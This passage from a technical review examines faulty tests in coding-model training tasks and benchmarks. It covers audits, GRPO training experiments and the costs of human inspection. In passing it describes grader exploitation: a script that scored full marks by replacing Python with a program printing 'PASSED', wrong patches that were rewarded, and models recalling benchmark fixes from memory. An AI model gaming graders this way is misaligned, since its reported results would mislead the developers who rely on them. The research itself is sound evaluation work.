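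These counts treat a program as wrong if it fails the extra tests, but the extra tests are sometimes wrong. Zhang therefore checked all 2,821 of Qwen's false positives against written rules and found that 47.6% of the programs were truly wrong. In the other cases, the extra tests had rejected correct code, used inputs that the task did not allow, required a different convention or hit a time or memory limit. The estimate fell from 68.8% as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests. The 47.6% figure is uncertain because the programs are clustered within tasks, and its range is about 36% to 61%. The shares for the other two models were 45% and 63%.

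The experiment compared two imperfect graders, one that accepted more wrong programs and one that rejected more correct ones. This may partly explain why the models finished so close together.

The models also did not learn to produce more false positives. These made up about 15% of Qwen's rewarded attempts throughout training, and the untrained models already gave many of the same wrong answers. On the task where this error persisted most, the 55 truly wrong programs were all different, so the model had not settled on one trick. When correct and wrong programs passed together, they received the same advantage, so training did not favour the wrong ones. But in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing attempt, every passing attempt was a false positive, so only wrong programs received positive advantage.

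A longer, 800-step test on two of the models found no growth either, though it could easily have missed a moderate increase for Llama. Zhang also checked whether the original tests did more harm on new tasks similar to the flagged ones. They appeared to do 1.6 points more harm for Qwen, but the DeepSeek results suggested the opposite.

### Training on tests that reject correct fixes

The SWE-Gym audit by Zhang and colleagues, a different group, found many more false negatives. 55% of the tasks they judged had a test that rejects at least one correct fix, and 26.1% of the passing patches on the remaining tasks were wrong. The training experiments that followed depend on how the group reached these verdicts.

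Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rated every assertion (individual check) in the tests meant to show whether the issue was resolved. If either model suspected that an assertion could reject a correct fix, coding agents wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue but differed from the reference fix in the suspect detail, then ran the tests on them. A task counted as flawed if the tests rejected an alternative fix and the model that wrote it considered it a reasonable reading of the issue. When the models disagreed or were unsure, they reviewed each other's fixes and debated, which cleared 171 of 374 tasks.

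Running the alternative fix shows that the test rejects it, but a model still has to judge whether the fix is reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect assertions without seeing the verdicts, and agreed in 33 cases that the issue and the project left the detail open. Those 33 included all 8 assertions from tasks that the model had never solved, but only 25 of the 37 from tasks it had sometimes solved, so the verdicts on the second group are less certain.

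A passing patch counted as wrong only if both models judged it wrong and a counterexample confirmed this. The counterexample was a script that gave the same output on the original code and the reference fix but a different output on the patch. This rule finds patches that break existing behaviour but misses those that resolve only part of the issue.

Flawed tests were much more common on tasks that looked hard. The researchers had a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model attempt each of 512 sampled original tasks eight times. Of the tasks it never solved, 74% had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it solved sometimes. Human labels from an earlier study gave similar figures, 61% and 21%. After the researchers repaired tasks by adding the missing requirement to the statement, the model solved them in 2.1 more of its eight attempts on average. The average did not change on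 unmodified tasks that they measured again.

Many developers discard tasks that a model never solves. Zhang and colleagues found that this removes the flawed tasks that affect training least. The 57 flawed tasks that were never solved made up 11.1% of the groups in GRPO training but only 0.9% of the groups with unequal rewards, so the model learned almost nothing from them. The 85 flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved made up 19.5% of the groups with unequal rewards, and a filter based on pass rates keeps all of them.

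In one of these tasks, the issue asked for a warning that pandas would stop accepting a certain kind of input, but it didn't give the wording. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced the original developers' sentence, and four of the others failed only because they had worded it differently. Training therefore rewarded the model for matching a sentence it had no way to infer from the task. In a task from moto, 30 of 40 attempts did what the issue asked but received no reward, while the only rewarded attempt did something extra.

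The researchers then trained the Qwen model with GRPO on four sets of 512 tasks. The first contained original tasks. The second contained tasks that had passed the audit, with the same mix of difficulty as the first. The third was the original set with easier tasks in place of the never-solved ones. The fourth was the audited set with additional tests to catch wrong patches. Each run lasted 80 steps, and the table gives the share of new tasks solved in one attempt, averaged over three runs.

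| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with additional tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than training on the original tasks. Scores from individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but every run on audited tasks had a higher average across both benchmarks than any run on original tasks. Filtering by pass rate showed no clear gain. The filter's low score on SWE-bench Pro came largely from one unusually poor run, so the evidence doesn't show that filtering does harm.

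The gain from the audit could have two causes. The audited set had fewer tasks that rewarded unstated details, and its hard tasks were ones the model could learn to solve. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences. It also provides little evidence about repairing task statements, since only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had repaired statements.

The new tests had no detectable effect on the scores. Zhang and colleagues turned the counterexamples into 493 tests for 143 tasks, and these caught about a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample from training. The average reward on those tasks fell by 13 points, mainly because the grading was stricter, since applying the new tests to patches from the earlier runs lowered the reward by about as much. In two runs, the model trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the model trained without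 them, so it had barely learned to avoid the mistakes they catch.

### Filters that keep the easy problems

When developers filter examples for a model to imitate, a false negative usually does little harm. But Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) found in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* that a strict filter can change what kind of problems a model learns from. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 model-written solutions, along with a fixed set of other examples. Every filter supplied the same number of solutions, so differences in the results reflect which solutions each filter kept. They averaged scores over several benchmarks and three training runs.

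Models wrote both the solutions and the tests. Requiring a solution to pass two tests instead of one raised the trained model's score by 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it again. The stricter filters removed a disproportionate number of hard problems.

Faulty tests can produce this effect even if every solution is correct. Suppose each test independently rejects 10% of solutions to easy problems and 30% of solutions to hard ones. With one test, 90% of the solutions to easy problems and 70% of the solutions to hard ones pass. With four tests, 66% of the solutions to easy problems pass all four, but only 24% of the solutions to hard ones do.

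Losing the hard problems hurts the model being trained. In a separate comparison by Gureja and colleagues, a model trained on a set with 40% hard and 20% easy problems scored 6 points higher than one trained on a set with those proportions reversed, although solutions in both sets had to pass only 60% of their tests.

Improving the tests helped more than adding more of them. In the basic version, the model writing the tests saw only the problem. Also showing it a solution and some existing tests, and asking it to look for untested cases, raised the score by 3 points. Showing it several solutions and asking for tests that at least one of them would fail raised the score by another point.

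Gureja and colleagues also tried accepting solutions that passed 70% of their tests. This helped when the tests were thorough, presumably because many of the extra solutions were good ones that a faulty test had rejected. With the basic tests, it made the model worse. Correctness still matters, since training on correct solutions gave a score 3 points higher than training on incorrect solutions to the same problems. In the HardTests experiment, attempts that passed its tests were also better training examples than attempts that failed.

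### Why some studies find larger gains

Two other studies report that cleaning up the tasks used for reinforcement learning helps, and one also reports that stronger tests help.

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team used an agent to inspect each task in its container and judge whether the instruction was clear and whether the tests matched it. The second question was harder. The version with the best overall result on that question had 75.9% precision and 87.2% recall against human labels. Tasks that a model never solved were again more likely to be defective. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but left them about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The filter removed unclear tasks, tasks with overly strict tests and tasks with overly loose tests together, so the comparison does not show which of these removals mattered.

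In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale, starting with 21,099 tasks from three existing collections. In 17,861 of them, the tests failed on the original code and passed with the reference fix. An agent then wrote plausible wrong patches from the issue alone and ran the tests on them. In 5,351 tasks, at least one wrong patch received the full reward. After removing these and other defective tasks, they kept 7,500, including 1,233 whose issues the agent had rewritten to state what the tests required.

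They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on these tasks and compared it with one trained on 7,500 tasks that the agent had rejected. The first model was ahead at all five points of comparison. The agent had rejected every task in the second set, whereas only 142 of the 512 original tasks in the SWE-Gym experiment had tests that reject correct fixes. A developer who cleaned up an ordinary collection should therefore expect a smaller benefit.

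The complete training runs suggest the same. After a full run on the curated tasks, Liu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model solved 65.0% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 47.4% before training. But a model of the same size that they trained on a single collection, with its issues and tests unchanged, solved 62.0%. The two models tied on the first version of SWE-bench Pro, and the single-collection model was slightly ahead on the newer version. The runs differed in more than task quality, so they do not isolate the effect of curation, but most of the improvement evidently came from training itself.

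The disagreement is clearest for stronger tests. Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 4,889 tasks where wrong patches had passed, then trained one model with the new tests and another with the old ones.

| Experiment | Tasks with stronger tests | Effect on new tasks | Tests that graded the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | All 250 | 0.20 points higher | The stronger tests |
| Zhang and colleagues | 143 of 512 | 0.1 points lower and 1.1 higher | The benchmarks' own |
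| Liu and colleagues | All 4,889 | Higher at every point compared | The benchmark's own |

In the third experiment, the model trained with stronger tests solved 59.1% of the benchmark after 200 training steps. The other model reached at most 55.5% in 350 steps.

The results may differ partly because the new tests corrected more grades in some experiments than in others. In Zhang's experiment, about 15% of Qwen's rewarded attempts were false positives and fewer than half of those were truly wrong, so only about 7% of the rewards went to wrong programs. In the SWE-Gym experiment, the new tests caught a quarter of the wrong patches, or about 7% of all passing patches. Liu and colleagues chose only tasks known to accept a wrong patch and strengthened the tests of every one, so they probably changed many more grades. Chance could also explain part of the difference, because most of their comparisons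 rest on a single training run.

Their training method may also make false positives more harmful. The system permanently retires a task when all eight attempts at it pass. By step 250, it had retired 40.9% of the tasks with the old tests and 29.0% with the new ones. Some of the difference must come from tasks that the model had not mastered, and retiring them too early would deprive it of useful practice. The other two experiments had no such rule.

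The type of error also matters. Egashira and colleagues found that false negatives only delayed learning, yet Zhang and colleagues gained most from removing tasks with false negatives. In the arithmetic experiment, a model could avoid every false negative by changing one habit. In SWE-Gym, one test requires a particular sentence and another requires a function that the task doesn't mention, so what a model learns from one flawed task helps little on another. The SWE-Gym runs were also short, and a delay would look the same as a permanent loss after 80 steps.

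Finally, the scores can hide an improvement. The SWE-bench tests accept some wrong patches, so a model that learned to write fewer of them would not score higher for it. Its score could even fall if it gave up on a task instead of submitting a wrong patch that would have passed. The lack of a clear gain in the SWE-Gym experiment is therefore weak evidence that stronger tests are useless. For the same reason, the gain in Liu and colleagues' experiment must come from passing the benchmark's tests on more tasks, not from avoiding mistakes that those tests miss. Grading the patches from both experiments with strengthened tests, such as those from SWE-ABS, would show whether the models had also learned to avoid those mistakes.

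## Why people still inspect generated tasks, and how well they do it

GenSim's developers warned in 2023 that generated tasks may need manual filtering, in which people inspect the tasks and remove or repair the defective ones before training. Automatic checks have improved since then, but the case for human inspection still rests on four claims:

- Automatic checks test only what someone has encoded.
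- A critic may share the misunderstanding of the model that wrote the task.
- Grading errors that recur on every attempt do not average out in training.
- People can notice a mismatch between a statement and its grader, at a cost that developers can bear.

### What automatic checks leave out

Running the code for GenSim's cylinder task could not reveal that the instruction described a different task from the one the code implemented. Ordinary software tasks have the same problem. For *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from mobile apps, people reviewed 541 tasks that had passed the execution checks and excluded 134 (24.8%), mostly because the statement was vague or the tests were inadequate.

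Developers can encode more checks. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes running deliberately wrong solutions as well as the reference solution. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes audits of agents' attempts, where tasks with disagreements are flagged for further review because the grader may not match the intended behaviour. But running code doesn't settle whether the agent or the grader was right, so someone still has to decide.

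### Whether people misread tasks too

The nine language models in Kohli's study shared so many errors that together they were about as informative as two independent judges. A critic may therefore approve a task because it misreads the task in the same way the task's author did.

People can share a misreading as well. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), two doctoral students judged whether 300 test inputs were valid for their programming problems. Each worked alone, in a different random order, and without knowing which method had produced an input. They agreed on 293 of the 300, or 97.7%. But one verdict was so common that two people guessing at the same rates would have agreed about 86.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

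kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two reviewers' chance-corrected agreement is (0.977 − 0.867) / (1 − 0.867), or about 0.83, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. According to the study, even this level of agreement does not establish that an interpretation both reviewers share is correct.

Human inspection is still useful if people are no more accurate than models, as long as the two make different mistakes, because each can then catch defects that the other misses.

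### How much the errors matter

Persistent errors do not always do much harm. In two of the three training experiments with stronger tests, scores barely changed.

Removing defective tasks seems to help more. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) used a tool called ExLabel to filter 5,000 tasks from the SWE-rebench collection, then trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on successful attempts at the remaining tasks. The model solved 66.2% of SWE-bench Verified, an improvement of 21.7% over training on the unfiltered tasks.

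ExLabel filters tasks automatically, but it learns its criteria from people. It assesses tasks that people have already labelled, compares its assessments with their labels, and stores the lessons for later tasks. One lesson is that tests should not require details that the task doesn't specify. The result is therefore evidence that human judgement is valuable, but not that people should inspect every task.

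### How 93 developers screened SWE-bench

SWE-bench and its successor offer the best test of whether people notice mismatches, because several groups have inspected the same tasks. In OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks from the original benchmark. OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully and used them to test applicants. Three developers then independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. They could also report other major problems in a free-text field.

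OpenAI used the most severe of the three reviewers' labels and discarded any task rated 2 or 3, so a single reviewer could remove a task. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. In all, the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540, from which OpenAI chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI did not report how often the three reviewers agreed.

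This rule works like a unanimous vote among critics. If each reviewer independently misses 30% of defects, only 2.7% of defects get past all three, but the rule also discards more sound tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that its filter was probably too strict.

### What the reviewers missed

Eighteen months later, OpenAI returned to 138 of the 500 tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked the problems they reported. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws. That is 82 tasks:

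- In 49, the tests enforced an implementation detail. One test for the code checker pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions.
- In 26, the tests checked behaviour that the statement did not request. One SymPy pull request fixed three issues, but the statement describes only one of them.
- Seven had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model struggled with, where flaws are more common. Even if the other 362 tasks had no flaws, 16.4% of the benchmark would be flawed. Independent mistakes by reviewers would not easily explain that many. If all of the roughly 1,160 discarded tasks had been defective, three independent reviewers who each missed 30% of defects would have let through only about 32 more. Either the reviewers missed a larger share, or they tended to miss the same defects, or the later engineers applied a stricter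 standard. OpenAI again gave no figure for agreement between reviewers.

The 2024 instructions also focused on tests that reject correct solutions. Reviewers could use only the free-text field to report tests that accept wrong ones, which helps explain why UTBoost and SWE-ABS later found so many weak tests in the same benchmark.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified partly because of flawed tests and partly because all the leading models it tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their reference fixes from memory. The two problems can reinforce each other. For example, in one task GPT-5.2 needed a parameter that the issue did not explicitly request, and its reasoning included the remembered detail that Django had introduced the parameter in version 4.1.

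### Two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter examined the instructions, tests and past attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways. In the first review, agents explored each project and ran its tests several times, and a researcher made the final judgement from their summaries, counting 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the second, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed an opinion before seeing the automatic analysis. They counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

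The agents and the engineers reported overlapping types of defect in 74% of cases. OpenAI did not report how often the five engineers agreed with each other. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents, so people do seem to have added something. But both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so neither could find defects among the other 445.

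*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set reported on the forum LessWrong, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. A lower figure than OpenAI's is expected, because a task with weak tests is still solvable. Outsiders cannot easily tell which tasks the two counts disagree on. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its findings but not its label for each task.

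### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* revised the tasks after an automated audit, then ran two more audits, which flagged 200 tasks. In one, an agent compared each task's statement with the tests and reference fix without running anything. In the other, a model studied failed attempts by four coding systems and judged whether the task was at fault. The audit of failed attempts flagged 39 tasks that the agent's comparison had missed.

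Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking the complaints. They rejected those about 45 tasks, most often claims that the statement gave away the solution. Where a complaint was right, they required the statement to mention any behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the reference fix implements it. They did not change tests to match a faulty statement.

A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, then wrote a solution from the revised statement alone. The revision went into the benchmark only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This check provides better evidence than a second reader's approval, though it tests only one solution.

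A final review also led to repairs in many tasks that the two audits had not flagged. The table shows the main reason for each change.

| Defect | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 |
| Statement contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Statement gives away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests are too weak | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
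| Other | 15 | 6 |

Small additions to a task statement could make a large difference. In one task, a program had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The tests checked for the name "Sample", but the statement lacked an instruction to remove the ending from "Sample.app". No system had solved the task before the engineers added that instruction, and all five systems they tried afterwards solved it. Each of the 642 remaining tasks was solved by at least one system, and the best system solved 99.4% of them.

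The developers also blocked agents from reaching the internet and changed the grader to apply each patch in a fresh container. Previously, a script could get full marks by replacing Python with a program that printed "PASSED".

Weak tests are the main gap in this work. The engineers generally did not write new tests, so they removed tasks whose tests they recognised as weak. Rajan's attacks on the repaired benchmark showed that they had missed some weak tests.

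### From benchmarks to training sets

SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro are evaluation sets. Many training sets come from the same kind of GitHub material but get less human screening. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) found mismatches between issues and the pull requests that resolved them in 13.6% of SWE-bench Verified, 24.3% of SWE-bench Multilingual and 44.3% of SWE-Gym, the only training set of the three.

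The comparison also suggests that people catch some defects better than others. Tests that require exact wording not given in the issue affected 15.9% of SWE-Gym's tasks but only 0.2% of SWE-bench Verified's. Pull requests that introduced a new bug or left the fix incomplete were about equally common in all three collections, at 6% to 8%. A reviewer can hardly recognise these faulty pull requests from the task alone, because the evidence is in later changes to the project.

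The rates from evaluation sets don't apply directly to generated tasks, because a statement and tests written by one model are more likely to share a mistake than to contradict each other. When they share a mistake, a reviewer has to compare the task with what was intended, which the task may not state.

Defects also have different effects in benchmarks and in training sets. A broken task that no model can solve lowers every score on a benchmark but has almost no effect in GRPO training. Developers of training sets can discard doubtful tasks more freely than benchmark developers can, as long as they don't remove most of the hard ones.

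### More reliable ways to inspect

Two annotators in the PAIChecker study independently labelled all 2,738 tasks in SWE-Gym and SWE-bench Multilingual by answering a structured set of questions, and a third person settled disagreements. The annotators' agreement was very high, with a kappa of 0.91 for whether a task had a mismatch and 0.86 for the type of mismatch.

Even so, the same study found only 68 mismatched tasks in all of SWE-bench Verified, whereas OpenAI's engineers found 82 flawed ones among 138. The definitions differ, and Wang and colleagues counted some things that OpenAI did not. A high kappa shows that two people apply a definition in the same way, but the definition may still miss some defects.

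*POSEIDON* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned scientific code into 97,659 training tasks, with one model writing them and another checking them. Three reviewers with research experience then independently examined each task in a sample of 600, chosen to cover every scientific field, task type and level of difficulty. The reviewers did not see the automatic checker's verdict or explanations.

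They checked seven points, including whether the statement determined a valid answer, whether the reference program computed what the statement described, and whether the grader rejected plausible wrong answers. They marked each point as pass, fail or uncertain, and did not count uncertain as a pass. A separate procedure ran the reference program twice and gave the grader at least two wrong outputs.

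Of the 600 tasks, 573 (95.5%) passed on every point. If these are treated as a simple random sample, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points, so the full collection probably contains between 2,800 and 6,000 tasks that would not pass. The reviewers recorded their verdicts before discussing them, but the paper does not report how often those verdicts differed. It also does not measure how many defects the reviewers missed, which could have been done by adding some tasks with known defects.

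In another approach, models look for defects and prove them by running code, and people check a sample of the verdicts. In the SWE-Gym audit by Zhang and colleagues, a different group, the two researchers who checked suspect assertions also received 30 that the models had not flagged. One researcher objected to three of these and the other to one, so they were not calling every assertion defective. A further check of 79 tasks that the audit had cleared found that only two had a test that rejects correct fixes.

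Running code made a modest difference to these verdicts. Claude's initial rating, based on reading alone, matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks, and GPT's on 95%. An audit based on reading alone might therefore be nearly as good, though nobody in that study trained a model on its results.

People can also review evidence that software has gathered. For Terminal-Bench, *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes a workflow that collects evidence from the task, earlier attempts and users' reports, then proposes a defect and a repair. The benchmark's maintainers decide which repairs to accept, and they released the accepted ones as Terminal-Bench 2.1. Human labels from earlier audits can also be reused, as in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, which tested its model judges on them without any new manual labelling.

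### What inspection costs

GenSim's inspectors needed about 12 seconds per task because they mostly watched videos. Software tasks take much longer to inspect. The professionals who checked a model judge's verdicts for *SWE-Cycle* (2026) averaged an hour per task. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* cites an estimate of 1.05 hours and about $100 per task. The engineers on SWE-Bench Pro V2 spent about two hours on each flagged task.

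The next table applies some of these rates to a collection of 10,000 tasks. The 20 minutes per task is an assumed time for a quick reading of the statement and tests.

| Tasks inspected | Time per task | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 12 seconds | 33 hours |
| All 10,000 | 20 minutes | 3,333 hours |
| All 10,000 | 1.05 hours | 10,500 hours |
| A random sample of 100 | 20 minutes | 33 hours |

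At $100 per task, reviewing the whole collection once would cost $1 million, and three independent reviews would cost $3 million.

A sample of 100 tasks is small enough for people to inspect, but it only gives an estimate of the defect rate. If 30 of the 100 tasks are defective, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 9 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 21% and 39%. This may be precise enough to decide whether to fix the generator. But if 30% of all 10,000 tasks are defective, removing only the defective tasks found in the sample leaves about 2,970 others.

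People could instead inspect only the tasks that an automatic checker flags. With its best model, PAIChecker found 91% of the mismatched tasks in SWE-Gym and wrongly flagged 7% of the others. If it did equally well on 10,000 tasks of which 3,000 were defective, it would flag about 2,730 defective tasks and 490 sound ones. Reviewing those 3,220 tasks at 20 minutes each would take people about 1,070 hours.

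Developers could also discard every task the checker flags without reviewing it. They would lose 490 sound tasks, which matters little if a model can easily generate more. About 270 defective tasks that the checker missed would remain either way. Unless reviewers also repair tasks, they would spend 1,070 hours only to keep those 490 sound tasks, or more than two hours for each one.

### What developers of training sets report

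Several recent training collections rely mainly on automatic filtering. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) released 32,079 tasks based on GitHub issues, filtered "without manual verification". The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that removes ambiguous tasks, inconsistent environments and tests that do not match the task. The POSEIDON reviewers looked at 0.6% of their collection.

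*SWE-Universe* (2026) aims to build millions of environments. Even at 12 seconds each, inspecting one million by hand would take 3,333 hours. An agent writes each grading script and tries it on the code before and after the fix. Another component rejects scripts that only search the files for the expected change without running the code, because such scripts would pass the before-and-after test.

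Developers are more cautious about how much can be automated than one would expect from these numbers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that good training tasks have traditionally required substantial manual effort and that the model is beginning to construct its own, but calls this ability "far from perfect". For evaluation sets, OpenAI considers models increasingly useful for finding defects that were once too costly to look for. It still wants experienced software developers to write the next benchmarks, partly because that allows more human oversight throughout the process.
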